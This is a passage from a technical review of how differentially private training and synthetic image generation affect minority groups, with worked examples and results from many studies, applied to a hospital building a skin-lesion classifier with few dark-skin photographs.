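MNIST has about a thousand test images of each digit, so chance cannot explain a 20-point drop. Clipping and noise did far more damage together than either did alone. When the algorithm added noise without clipping, the gradients for the 8s were long enough to stand out. When it clipped without adding noise, small but consistent gradients could still add up over many steps. When it did both, the two or three 8s in a typical batch contributed at most two or three to the gradient sum, against noise of 0.8 in every direction. The average gradient for the 8s was still 110 after 60 passes through the data, which suggests the network was far from having learned them.

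Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but used more of the privacy budget. In an experiment with photographs of plants and animals, the private classifier recognised reptiles well even though they were fairly rare. The effect on a group therefore depends on how hard it is to learn as well as how rare it is. In another face experiment, which compared 72 combinations of age, sex and skin colour, the groups with the lowest accuracy under ordinary training tended to lose the most accuracy under DP-SGD.

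### Steps in the wrong direction

Clipping changes both the length and the direction of the combined gradient. If the two groups' gradients in the worked example are at right angles, clipping shortens the combined gradient by only 11%, from 136 to 121, but turns it about 20 degrees towards the majority. A developer can make up for the shortening by taking longer steps, but this doesn't correct the direction.

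Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, argue that these errors of direction are the main cause of unequal losses. They say that noise is less harmful because it is random and tends to cancel out over many steps, whereas clipping shifts the gradient the same way each time. To separate the two effects of clipping, they trained two digit classifiers without noise, one using gradients with the right direction but the clipped length, and the other using gradients with the clipped direction. Accuracy on rare 8s was 93.5% with the clipped length and 84.1% with the clipped direction. On common 2s, it was 99.0% and 96.8%.

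Their remedy shrinks all the gradients in a batch by the same factor, which preserves the direction of the sum. The algorithm keeps a running upper limit Z, set a little above the longest gradients so far, and multiplies each gradient by C/Z. It still clips any that exceed Z. They tested this on CelebA faces, using a classifier for sex and eyeglasses as the subgroup. Eyeglasses appear in 12% of the men's images and 2% of the women's.

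| Training (ε = 2.49 where private) | Accuracy without eyeglasses | Accuracy with eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| DP-SGD | 86.5% | 74.0% |
| DP-SGD with uniform scaling | 94.2% | 84.5% |

Uniform scaling cut the loss for people with eyeglasses from 15.7 points to 5.2, and the loss for everyone else from 9.3 to 1.6. When only about 1% of the training images of digits were 8s, accuracy on 8s was 84.3% with ordinary training, 26.3% with DP-SGD and 65.5% with scaling. The method doesn't require group labels, which is useful when a hospital has no reliable data on skin tone.

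Part of the improvement may reflect a weak comparison. Multiplying every gradient by C/Z and clipping those above Z gives the same step as ordinary DP-SGD with a limit of Z and a step size C/Z times as large. The method therefore amounts to choosing a higher limit automatically, and the DP-SGD it beat may have had a limit that was too low. Carefully tuning the limit in ordinary DP-SGD might achieve much the same improvement. Esipova and colleagues also note that their method addresses only the unfairness that privacy adds. The people with eyeglasses were already six points behind before any privacy protection.

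### Large collections and pretrained networks

The extra loss for small groups is avoidable. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) took a network pretrained on 14 million public images of everyday things and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays with DP-SGD. They used very large batches, tuned the noise carefully and averaged the network's weights over training. On CheXpert, a collection of 224,000 X-rays, the AUROC was 0.892 at ε = 8 and 0.863 at the stricter ε = 1, compared with 0.900 for the same network without privacy.

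They then measured how far the AUROC for each age, sex and race subgroup differed from that of the whole population in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,000 X-rays. These differences were not systematically larger with privacy than without it. The differences varied more in small subgroups, but the average change was close to zero regardless of size. This is probably because the pretrained network needed to learn much less from the private images, so there was less for clipping and noise to disrupt.

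A hospital with nine hundred photographs cannot count on the same result. Berrada and colleagues give a rough formula for the privacy budget after T steps with batches of B images from a collection of N:

ε ≈ B√T / (σN)

With the same batch size, number of steps and noise, ε would be about 250 times as large for 900 photographs as for 224,000. To lower it, the hospital would need much more noise, much smaller batches or far fewer steps. This fits Chung and colleagues' result on 2,000 CheXpert X-rays, where DP-SGD barely beat guessing at ε = 10, although their network and training methods also differed.

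At commonly used privacy budgets, the definition of differential privacy does not prevent a model from learning from thirty photographs. If ε is 1 for one photograph, removing all thirty can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e³⁰, or about ten trillion. At ε = 0.01, the factor would be at most 1.35 (ignoring δ), and the model could learn almost nothing from them. At larger budgets, the loss comes from how a particular algorithm adds noise, and a better algorithm might avoid it.

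### What happens to a minority in private synthetic data

A private generator can produce too few or too many examples of a minority group, and the examples it does produce can be wrong. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022) examined both problems in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, mostly with tables of census, hospital and shopping records. They compared three generators at several privacy budgets, trained each one ten times and drew ten synthetic datasets from each trained version.

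PrivBayes, which builds synthetic records from noisy counts, made group sizes more equal. This happens because a count cannot be negative. Suppose there are ten people in a category and the algorithm adds noise with an average size of 20. Some noisy counts fall below zero, and PrivBayes replaces them with zero. For a true count c and Laplace noise (the kind PrivBayes uses) of average size b, the average result is

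c + (b/2) × e^(−c/b)

which is about 16 when c is 10 and b is 20. A category of a thousand people stays at almost exactly a thousand, so the rare category's share grows by roughly 60%. Ganev and colleagues call this the Robin Hood effect.

PATE-GAN did the opposite, which is called the Matthew effect. It is built on PATE, which divides the private data among many "teacher" models and adds noise to their combined votes. In PATE-GAN, the teachers vote on whether a record looks real, and the votes guide the generator's training. When women made up less than a tenth of the census records, PATE-GAN produced hardly any women except at the strictest privacy budget. A third generator, DP-WGAN, which uses DP-SGD, roughly preserved group sizes in some experiments but not in others.

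Noise is only one cause of PATE-GAN's trouble with rare groups. When Ganev and colleagues cut the 8s in MNIST to a tenth of their usual number, PATE-GAN produced no 8s, even without privacy protection. The teachers may have classified too few 8s as real for the generator to learn to make them. When a quarter of the 8s were kept, accuracy also fell sharply for 2s, 5s and 9s, which can look like 8s. A similar problem in skin images could affect common conditions that resemble a rare one.

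Classifiers trained on the synthetic records generally lost more accuracy on the minority, whether its share of the data grew or shrank. With PrivBayes, a larger share was not enough to prevent this, because many of the extra records came from noise rather than from people. PATE has a problem with rare groups, but below ε = 10, classifiers trained on PATE-GAN's output were more accurate for both sexes than private classifiers trained on the real records. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) also found that training classifiers on images of digits had a much less unequal effect with PATE than with DP-SGD.

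A conditional generator removes part of the problem, because the user chooses how many images of each kind to request. But the request has to specify skin tone. If a hospital asks only for a certain number of melanomas, the generator determines how many will show dark skin.

### Why the minority's share predicts fairness

Bullwinkel, Grabarz and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at group size in *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data*. They ran four generators on census records and on the COMPAS dataset, which American researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. They made ten synthetic datasets at each whole-number budget from ε = 1 to ε = 8, trained simple linear classifiers on them, and tested the classifiers on real records. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in true positive rates (sensitivity) and in false positive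 rates.

On average, three of the four generators made classifiers less fair than real data did. On one set of census records, the differences between men and women nearly doubled. The same three generators had often reduced the share of a minority defined by both group and outcome, such as women with high incomes, and unfairness was greatest where they had reduced it most. If a generator produces too few high-earning women, a classifier will learn to associate women with low incomes and will miss more of those who earn well.

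The fourth generator, MST, preserved the real proportions almost exactly. Classifiers trained on its data were nearly as accurate and fair as those trained on real data. MST adds noise to selected summary tables, such as the number of people with each combination of sex and income, and then builds records that match them. This works when a few columns contain most of the relevant information. Photographs have no such columns, so MST's success with tables is little evidence of how well it would work with images.

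For the other generators, Bullwinkel and colleagues tried discarding records at random until all four combinations of group and outcome were the same size. This raised the minority's share in the synthetic data and made the classifiers fairer, with almost no loss of accuracy. The result is further evidence that the minority's share affects fairness and isn't merely correlated with it. But discarding records this way complicates the privacy guarantee, because adding one person to the smallest combination means keeping one more record from each of the other three. A single person can therefore change up to four records, and the calculation of ε has to allow for this.

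The same remedy would leave a hospital with too little data if only 30 of its 900 images showed dark skin. Matching those with 30 images of light skin would mean discarding the other 840. If only 10 of the 30 dark-skin images showed melanoma, balancing the diagnoses as well would leave 40 images in total.

Stronger privacy did not clearly make the classifiers less fair. Results usually varied more within a single value of ε than between values. *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models* (Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2021) also found that more privacy reduced accuracy on tabular data but did not necessarily increase bias. According to Ganev and colleagues, *Can You Fake It Until You Make It?* (Cheng, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2021) similarly found that training on private synthetic images greatly reduced accuracy and gave the majority more influence, but did not worsen measures of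 group fairness. That experiment used one generator and groups of equal size, so it did not test the effect of a shrinking minority. The large overall loss of accuracy may also have kept the gaps between groups small by lowering the better-performing groups' results.

### Private diffusion models and faces

Archbold and colleagues tested whether rarity predicts losses in a modern image generator. They pretrained a diffusion model on 100,000 computer-rendered faces, then fine-tuned it on CelebA and FairFace. As with DP-LDM in the skin benchmark, fine-tuning on the private images updated only some of the model's attention layers. They compared fine-tuning without privacy to fine-tuning at ε = 10 and ε = 1. In each case they generated images with the same labels as the originals, which kept the number of each kind constant.

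They then trained ResNet-18 classifiers on the synthetic faces, giving rare labels extra weight, and tested the classifiers on real faces. The table includes the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the synthetic images differ from the real ones in the features that a standard network detects, so a lower FID is better.

| Dataset | Score | No privacy | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
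| CelebA | AUROC | 0.891 | 0.789 | 0.548 |
| CelebA | F1 | 0.605 | 0.459 | 0.267 |
| CelebA | FID | 10.1 | 15.9 | 38.7 |
| FairFace | AUROC | 0.872 | 0.595 | 0.514 |
| FairFace | F1 | 0.581 | 0.309 | 0.251 |
| FairFace | FID | 12.2 | 31.2 | 62.4 |

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. At ε = 10, the CelebA classifier lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing, and the FairFace classifier lost about three-quarters. At ε = 1, both lost nearly all of it. Archbold and colleagues attribute the worse results on FairFace to its more varied poses, backgrounds and lighting.

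Each label's percentage fall in AUROC was compared with how common the label was. A negative correlation means that rarer labels tended to lose more.

| Dataset | ε | Correlation (r) | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10 | −0.08 | 0.56 |
| CelebA | 1 | −0.11 | 0.72 |
| FairFace | 10 | −0.73 | 0.006 |
| FairFace | 1 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

Rarity predicted losses only for FairFace at ε = 10. At ε = 1, scores are too close to guessing for differences between groups to show, so they are not evidence that stronger privacy treats groups more equally. FairFace scores fell by 41% on average at ε = 1, and a fall to guessing would have been 43%. CelebA's scores leave only slightly more room for differences. If every label falls to 0.5, the size of the loss depends on how easy the label was to recognise originally, so one that started at 0.95 loses 47% and one that started at 0.75 loses 33%.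 Privacy budgets between 1 and 10 would be more informative.

The correlation for FairFace at ε = 10 is harder to dismiss, but it probably has little to do with race. FairFace was designed to balance racial groups, so their shares differ much less than those of the age bands. Each sex also makes up a far larger share of the data than any one race or age band, because there are only two sexes. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect heavy losses for the rarest age bands and smaller losses for the two sexes.

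These scores also differ from subgroup accuracy. The AUROC for "Black" measures how well a classifier recognises which faces have that label, not how well a classifier for some other purpose works on Black people. For the hospital, the equivalent would be testing whether a classifier can recognise dark skin, when patients need one that can recognise melanoma on it.

Archbold and colleagues point out several labels whose scores fell a lot despite being fairly common, including smiling, neckties and eyeglasses in CelebA. They suggest that features confined to a small part of the face have fewer redundant visual cues to withstand the noise. Smiling is a good example of a common label, but eyeglasses are a weak one, since they appear in no more than 12% of either sex's images by Esipova and colleagues' count. The FairFace examples include people in their twenties and the Latino or Hispanic group,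 which each lost more than 20%, but those losses are not remarkable because the average score fell by 32%.

Nobody has tested the suggestion directly, for example by measuring how much of the image each feature occupies and comparing that with its loss. Resolution may also play a part, because the images were only 64 pixels wide and eyeglasses take up few pixels. If the suggestion is right, it matters for dermatology, because skin tone fills most of a photograph while the signs that separate melanoma from a harmless mole may occupy a small part of it. A private generator could then produce convincing dark skin with unreliable lesions, and a person checking the images for diversity would not notice the problem.

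### Balancing the groups before adding noise

Giving a scarce group more weight in training conflicts with DP-SGD. In the worked example, multiplying the minority's gradients by four before clipping has no effect because clipping cuts them back to 1. Multiplying them after clipping lets one photograph contribute 4 to the sum, so noise designed to hide a contribution of 1 no longer gives the stated privacy guarantee.

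*PFGuard* (Kim, Roh and colleagues, 2024) avoids this conflict by using PATE's teachers. It divides the private images among the teachers, and each teacher trains on balanced batches that include minority images more often. The teachers have no privacy protection and are kept secret, and the generator learns only from their combined, noisy output. Each photograph can influence only one teacher, however often that teacher uses it, so sampling minority images more often does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

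PFGuard was tested mainly on MNIST, with some digits rotated to create a minority subgroup. The table compares PFGuard with other ways of making a private GAN fairer. The minority's share is calculated from the reported measure of imbalance.

| Method | Actual ε | Minority's share of images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private GAN alone | 10 | About 23% | 78.0 |
| With reweighting | 13 | About 47% | 106.9 |
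| With Esipova and colleagues' scaling | 10 | 0% | 127.0 |
| With PFGuard | 10 | About 33% | 83.7 |

Reweighting balanced the groups best but exceeded the privacy budget and made the images much worse. Uniform scaling, which had worked well for classifiers, produced a generator that made no minority images, so a remedy for private classifiers may fail badly in a private generator. PFGuard improved the balance and reduced image quality only slightly. When Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on the images, its accuracy stayed at 92.7%, while the largest accuracy gap between the two subgroups within a class fell from 17.2 points to 6.3. The 6.3-point gap varied by about six points between runs.

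PFGuard also worked without group labels when it had a balanced public dataset a tenth the size of the private one. The minority's share then rose to about 47%. This could help a hospital with poor skin-tone labels if suitable public photographs exist.

Kim and colleagues recommend using no more teachers than there are images in the smallest group, so that each teacher can expect at least one. In their tests with 1,000 teachers, accuracy on the rare digit fell noticeably when it had fewer than 1,000 images. Under this recommendation, the hospital could have at most thirty teachers, each with about thirty photographs, one of them showing dark skin. The noise must hide a single teacher's contribution however many teachers there are, so relative to the total it would be about 33 times as large with thirty teachers as with a thousand.

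There is also little evidence yet that PFGuard works on realistic images. Kim and colleagues included CelebA faces but relied on digits for their subgroup tests because private generators did so poorly on complex images. All the results above are at ε = 10, a weak privacy guarantee.

Much of the newer work on combining privacy and fairness deals with tabular data. Fazeliasl, Kong and colleagues (2026) propose a generator for such data in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Framework for Private, Fair, and Balanced Tabular Data Synthesis*, and de Resende and Arcolezi (2026) compare ways of making classifiers trained on private synthetic records fairer in *Where to Intervene?*. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2025) balances the groups during private training and removes information about the protected attribute from the model's internal representation. Removing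 that information makes sense for a decision about income, but a generator of skin images has to represent skin tone to show how disease looks on lighter and darker skin.

*Synthesize Privacy-Preserving High-Resolution Images via Private Textual Intermediaries* (2025) avoids training a private image generator. An existing model describes each private photograph in words, a version of the Private Evolution algorithm privately produces similar descriptions, and a public text-to-image model turns these into pictures. To choose the new descriptions, the algorithm has each real description vote for the most similar candidates and adds noise to the votes. This requires no gradient clipping, but a rare group can still be poorly represented, because thirty descriptions of dark skin cast few votes. A description may also omit skin tone or the details that distinguish one cancer from another, and the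 text-to-image model would then have to fill them in based on the public pictures it was trained on.

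## Why a generator can misrepresent a minority without privacy noise

A generator trained without privacy noise can still represent some groups worse than others. When Andrey and colleagues trained noise-free generators on US census records, the synthetic records matched white people's data more closely than black people's. They attribute such differences to limits in what a model can express, scarce examples, and fitting procedures that favour the majority. All three can arise with skin images.

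### What can go wrong without noise

Approximation error arises when a model cannot represent a group's data, however many examples it is trained on. Suppose a generator draws each disease in a fixed way and sets the skin colour separately. SkinCon's labels suggest that the same disease shows less redness and more darkening on dark skin. If so, this generator cannot draw the disease correctly on dark skin.

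Estimation error comes from having too few examples. Suppose ten of the hospital's thirty dark-skin photographs show melanoma, and one form of the disease accounts for a tenth of melanomas on dark skin. The chance that none of the ten photographs shows that form is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In that case, the generator may produce a thousand dark-skin melanomas that all repeat the same type of lesion. With 300 photographs, the chance of missing that form would be practically zero.

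Training can also settle on a solution that suits the majority, even if the model could represent a better one. It usually reduces the average error over all images. With 870 photographs of light skin and 30 of dark skin, the same improvement per image lowers that average 29 times as much for light skin. The network may learn what lesions look like from light skin and then simply darken the picture, so that its dark-skin images show recoloured light-skin lesions. Some developers recolour lesions deliberately. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) describes this as a cheap way to diversify a dataset, but warns that the clinical validity of synthetic images of diverse skin remains largely unverified.

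For group k, let Pₖ be the real distribution of images, P\*ₖ the closest distribution the model can express, and P̃ₖ the one it ends up with. For any distance d that obeys the triangle inequality,

d(Pₖ, P̃ₖ) ≤ d(Pₖ, P\*ₖ) + d(P\*ₖ, P̃ₖ)

The first term on the right is the approximation error, and the second is the error from scarce data and poor fitting. More photographs can reduce only the second. A more flexible model reduces the first but usually needs more photographs to keep the second small.

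### Artificial data with a known answer

To separate these causes, Andrey and colleagues created artificial populations whose true distributions they knew. Each record had six yes-or-no attributes, one of which was the person's group. They varied group 1's share of the records and how many other attributes each attribute could directly depend on.

| Setting | Group 1's share | Most direct dependencies, group 1 | Most direct dependencies, group 0 |
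|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Fewer samples | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Higher complexity | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| Double disadvantage | 10% | 3 | 2 |

They drew ten random versions of each setting, with 40,000 records in each, and compared real and synthetic records by the total variation distance:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(ω) − Q(ω)|

The sum runs over every possible combination of attributes ω. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

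They tested four generators for tables: PrivBayes, MST, GreedyBayes and AIM. GreedyBayes is closely related to PrivBayes. It adds no noise and limits each attribute to a set number of direct dependencies. AIM repeatedly picks small sets of columns that its current model fits badly, measures how often their values occur together, and updates the model to match.

When group 1 supplied only a tenth of the records, every method without noise represented it less accurately than group 0. PrivBayes at ε = 100, which adds very little noise, was nearly perfect for both groups but slightly worse for the smaller one. With equal group sizes, extra complexity alone caused a disparity in the simpler models. MST, which can link attributes only in a tree without loops, rarely favoured either group in the base setting but almost always favoured group 0 in the higher-complexity one.

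The two disadvantages also compounded each other. Without noise, AIM handled the extra complexity well when the groups were the same size, but the disparity was larger when the minority was both smaller and more complex than when it was only smaller. Andrey and colleagues suggest that AIM chose a structure that suited the majority but was too simple for the minority.

### American census records

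The census data covered about 490,000 people in the five most populous states, with about ten times as many white people as black people. Andrey and colleagues used 80% of the records for training and generated 500,000 synthetic ones. They then trained classifiers to predict income level and tested them on real records, repeating the whole process with ten random splits.

Classifiers trained on real data had an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.89 for each combination of race and sex. The table shows how much AUROC fell, in hundredths, when synthetic records replaced the real ones. "Shared" means one generator for everyone, and "separate" means one for each of the four groups.

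| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, no noise, shared | 0.74 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.48 |
| AIM, no noise, separate | 0.68 | 1.18 | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| AIM, ε = 10, shared | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| AIM, ε = 10, separate | 0.62 | 0.77 | 1.21 | 0.75 |
| AIM, ε = 1, shared | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| AIM, ε = 1, separate | 1.36 | 1.56 | 2.55 | 2.71 |
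| MST, no noise, shared | 7.94 | 10.36 | 8.02 | 9.93 |
| MST, no noise, separate | 7.29 | 12.69 | 16.17 | 11.43 |
| MST, ε = 1, shared | 7.93 | 10.35 | 8.03 | 9.95 |
| MST, ε = 1, separate | 7.33 | 12.79 | 16.67 | 11.92 |

With a shared AIM generator and no noise, black women lost 1.48 points and white men lost 0.74. Both losses are small, but the groups differed more in how closely their synthetic records matched the real ones. The total variation distance between real and synthetic data, averaged over pairs of columns, was 0.12 for black men and 0.03 for white men. Scarce data alone probably doesn't explain this, because the training set had roughly 36,000 black people and using separate generators cut the distance for black men to 0.03.

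MST's much larger losses are mostly approximation error, since they barely changed with the amount of noise. A tree that links 12 columns directly preserves the relationships between only 11 of the 66 possible pairs. It captures the others only through intermediate columns, which weakens them.

### One generator per group

Training a separate generator for each group lets each one fit its own group's structure. This need not weaken the privacy guarantee. Each person belongs to only one group, so every generator can use nearly the full privacy budget, ε. Andrey and colleagues set aside 1% of ε to measure the group sizes.

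The method worked best with AIM at moderate or weak privacy (ε = 10 and ε = 100), where classifiers lost less accuracy for all four groups. Without noise, the method mainly helped black women, whose loss fell from 1.48 points to 0.82, while the losses for black men and white women rose slightly.

Separate generators also have a drawback, because each must relearn patterns common to everyone from its own group's records, and a small group has fewer records. Privacy noise makes this worse because it distorts small counts more. At ε = 1, separate AIM generators increased the loss for black women from 1.91 to 2.71 points.

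With MST at ε = 1, separate generators raised the loss for black men from 8.03 points to 16.67. The loss also doubled without noise, so noise was not the main cause. Without noise, the separate generator matched black men's data more closely overall, with the average distance over pairs of columns falling from 0.16 to 0.07. Andrey and colleagues suggest that separate models can lose relationships that matter for the classifier even when the average match improves. A tree for black men might, for example, link income directly to only one weak predictor. Separate generators therefore need testing on the classifier's task as well as on how closely the synthetic data resemble the real data.

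The hospital would have only thirty photographs to train a separate generator for dark skin. Starting from a pretrained model would help, but the generator could learn nothing about dark skin from the other 870 photographs. A better approach, which Andrey and colleagues suggest for future work, might be to learn what the groups have in common from all the photographs and learn only the differences separately.

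They expect image generators to make the same kinds of error but think the errors will be harder to tell apart, because nobody can list the distributions that a large neural network can express. Image generators sometimes favour one group even without privacy noise. *On the Fairness of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2021) reports GANs that were trained on equal numbers of two groups of digits but produced unequal numbers. A GAN trained on CelebA made few dark-skinned faces, and most of those were of poor quality.

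*Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) distinguishes between copying an imbalance in the training data and making it worse. The size of the added imbalance depends on the model. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025), large diffusion models changed the proportions of attributes less than small diffusion models or a type of GAN, despite similar image-quality scores. Those results come from CelebA and a collection of fashion photographs, so they may not apply to medical images.

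### Training on an earlier generator's output

Errors can build up if the outside team trains its own generator on the hospital's synthetic images and passes the results on. Suppose each new generator draws 900 images at random, with replacement, from the previous generator's 900. After ten rounds, any particular photograph has an 84% chance of having vanished, so on average only about five of the thirty dark-skin originals remain. The chance that all thirty have vanished is about 0.6%. Dark skin would still make up about a thirtieth of the images on average, but with far less variety. A real generator can also invent images, which may add useful variation or new errors.

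*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) tested two kinds of chains of successively trained models. In the first, a single generator supplied the images, and each classifier learned from labels that the previous classifier had assigned. In the second, each generator also learned from the previous generator's output. The chains ran for 40 generations on coloured digits and for 5 to 10 on CelebA and FairFace.

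On coloured digits, the classifier chains lost 10 to 15 points of accuracy. On FairFace, where they predicted sex, accuracy fell from 57% to chance level within ten generations, and the gap in error rates between groups grew by 0.2. When the generators were chained too, the minority sex in CelebA eventually fell to 0% of the images, as measured by a classifier trained on the original photographs. That classifier may be unreliable on badly degraded faces. FairFace images also deteriorated, but the proportions of the groups stayed steady.

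Wyllie and colleagues found that each classifier looked nearly perfect in both accuracy and fairness when they scored it against its predecessor's labels. The decline showed up only on real test data, and using real data for half of the training set slowed it considerably.

The experiments by Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, are closer to augmentation because they kept the real images throughout. Each new generator learned from the real images and a limited stock of recent synthetic ones, and the older synthetic images dropped out as new ones arrived. Zhang and colleagues then trained several kinds of classifier on the mixture. The results varied by dataset:

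- **Coloured digits, ten generations.** Most classifiers became more accurate, and the average gaps between colour groups changed little or shrank slightly. Starting with an uneven mix of colours did not make bias grow much faster. However, results for the worst-performing subgroups improved with some networks and declined with others.
- **CIFAR-100, ten generations.** This collection of small everyday pictures has 100 categories, which the researchers merged into 20 classes of five subgroups. Without pretraining, the largest gap between subgroups shrank for every classifier, but accuracy often fell as well, by up to 20% for the smallest network. Some of the apparent progress may therefore be levelling down. Pretrained classifiers began with higher accuracy but deteriorated faster, and more of them became less fair.
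- **Hard ImageNet, four generations.** The objects in this collection usually appear against typical backgrounds, which a classifier can use as a shortcut. Accuracy tended to fall for the larger classifiers, but all of them came to rely less on the background.

Zhang and colleagues propose that bias is multiplied by some factor A in each generation:

bias(t + 1) = A × bias(t)

It grows if A is above 1 and shrinks if A is below 1. They conjecture that A rises with the bias already in the dataset, with poor image quality and with the generator's tendency to produce common kinds of image, and falls with the classifier's capacity to resist bias. This does not explain why a poor generator sometimes narrowed the gaps. Taori and Hashimoto found in *Data Feedback Loops* that the growth of bias depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

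Language models give mixed results too. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeatedly retrained a small model on biographies it had written. After five rounds, a measure of the gender gap in recognising professions had risen from 13.2 to 19.4 when the model wrote each biography by continuing the opening of a real one. When it worked from three complete examples instead, the measure was almost unchanged at 13.5.

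None of these experiments tested skin tone in medical images. They show that bias can grow when models learn from synthetic data, but the result depends on the generator, the classifier and the supply of real data. When a hospital releases a set of synthetic images, others may train new generators on them, and the bias could grow with each generation. The hospital can reduce this risk by labelling the images as synthetic and asking recipients not to train new generators on them alone.

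### Can equal sampling correct the bias?

A generator can also produce a more balanced dataset than the one it learned from. Van Breugel and van der Schaar argue that developers can generate fair data from unfair data by constraining the generator. An early example is *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data* (2021), in which Tiwald, Ebert and Soukup penalised a generator of census records when income depended on sex. Women were a third as likely as men to have a high income in the real data, but 88% as likely in the synthetic data. Accuracy on real records fell from 85.5% to 84.1%, and the F1 score from 67.0% to 59.8%.

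For skin images, the usual proposal is the simpler one of asking the generator for the same number of images for each combination of skin tone and diagnosis. This corrects the proportions without changing how a disease relates to skin tone within the images. But it works only if the hospital knows the skin tone in each photograph, the generator follows the request, and the images preserve the variety within each group.

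Even with a low error rate, most photographs labeled as a rare group can belong to another group. If software mislabels 5% of the 870 light-skin photographs as dark and labels every dark-skin photograph correctly, the "dark" set will contain about 44 light-skin photographs and 30 dark-skin ones. A generator trained on these labels could produce light skin more than half the time when prompted for dark skin.

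*DermDiff* (2025) describes a diffusion model that generated 10,000 benign and 10,000 malignant images for each of three skin tones. It also reports that estimating skin tone from pixel colours worked well only for lighter skin on Diverse Dermatology Images. The hospital has only thirty photographs of dark skin, so dermatologists could check all of them, along with any others that the software labels dark.

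A generator may not produce the skin tone it is asked for. Watanabe and colleagues' synthetic melanomas did not reliably match the requested skin type, perhaps because of the labels or lighting. Lu tested general image generators with 200 images per skin tone. SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, performed poorly on dark skin, while FLUX did worse on light skin. FLUX also tended to make skin darker when the prompt mentioned braided hair, even if the prompt asked for pale skin. A medical generator could make a similar mistake if a diagnosis appeared mostly with one skin tone in its training data.

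Telling a generator to avoid the majority is also not enough. *RAIGen* (2026) reports that when Stable Diffusion was told to avoid white people in images of doctors and managers, the share of white people fell sharply, but the other groups did not gain equally. Developers should therefore request each skin tone directly and check the results.

Some generators follow such requests, even for combinations missing from their training data. Ibrahim and colleagues left chest X-rays of 16 combinations of age, sex and race out of the training data, eight combinations at a time, then had their generator, CompDiff, produce them from what it had learned about each attribute. Two radiologists rated its images 4.17 out of 5 for realism on average, compared with 4.92 for a small number of real X-rays. On a scale from −2 to +2, the match with the requested medical findings averaged 0.47 for CompDiff and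 0.75 for the real X-rays.

This is good evidence that a generator can handle a combination missing from its training data. But CompDiff's training data had many examples of each attribute on its own, and lung disease probably looks much the same on X-rays of people of different races. Skin disease can look different on light and dark skin, so a generator that has learned "melanoma" and "dark skin" separately may combine them incorrectly.

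Equal sampling changes how many examples each group has, but not how well they represent the group. In Andrey and colleagues' census experiment, the noise-free AIM generator could have produced any number of records for black men, but they would still have matched real black men less closely than its records for white men matched real white men. Wyllie and colleagues usually reduced unfairness by trying to balance the groups in each training batch, but on FairFace the generator made too few usable examples of the smallest groups.

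Even good image generators can leave out much of the variety in real images. Ibrahim and colleagues found that only 14% of real chest X-rays had a synthetic one nearby in a network's feature space when the generator was CompDiff, and 8% to 10% did for two competing generators. These figures cover all patients. Rare groups may fare worse, since diffusion models tend to handle common kinds of image better than rare ones (*Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization*, 2026).

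Average quality scores may not show whether a generator misrepresents a minority. In *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026), synthetic images of dark skin ranked worst of three skin tones by FID but best by kernel inception distance, a similar measure. In the same paper, classifiers trained on a mixture of synthetic healthy skin and lesions transferred onto other skin were 1.2% less accurate than those trained on real images. The paper attributes this to the limited variety of lesion shapes, but the real dataset, Diverse Dermatology Images, is small enough that a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

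One way to preserve more variety is to divide each group into clusters of similar images and fine-tune a separate model on each, as Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*. With only thirty photographs of dark skin, five equal clusters would give each model just six to learn from.

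## Adding synthetic images of darker skin to real training data

A team that has real photographs can add synthetic images of whatever its dataset lacks, which in dermatology is usually darker skin. Augmentation can show whether a generator makes useful images of disease on skin tones that were rare in its training data, but it doesn't test whether synthetic images can replace real ones.

Reported gains from adding synthetic images are easy to overestimate, because test sets often contain few images of dark skin and the generator's training data may have included images of the test patients. Repeating the real photographs of dark skin, altering their colours or collecting new ones might have worked as well or better.

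### Four ways to make the images

The most cautious method keeps a real lesion and has an image model redraw only its surroundings, so the model does not have to generate signs of the disease. But the surrounding skin can also matter for diagnosis. A doctor may want to know whether redness spreads past the edge of the lesion or whether there are other lesions nearby, and the model may replace both with smooth skin. Some developers instead have the model redraw the centre of the picture, so it has to generate the lesion itself.

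A second method fine-tunes a diffusion model for each disease. DreamBooth, a common technique for this, trains the model on a handful of pictures of a new subject. With so few examples, the model may not separate features of the disease from features of the patients. If most of the psoriasis photographs show light-skinned elbows, the model may generate light-skinned elbows whenever a user asks for psoriasis.

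The third method, which conditions a single model on both diagnosis and skin type, is the most likely to get colour wrong. Inflammation that looks pink or red on light skin often looks purple, grey or dark brown on dark skin, and can be hard to see. A generator trained on eczema images mostly from light skin may put bright red patches on a dark arm. A classifier trained on such images would learn to rely on a sign that many dark-skinned patients do not show.

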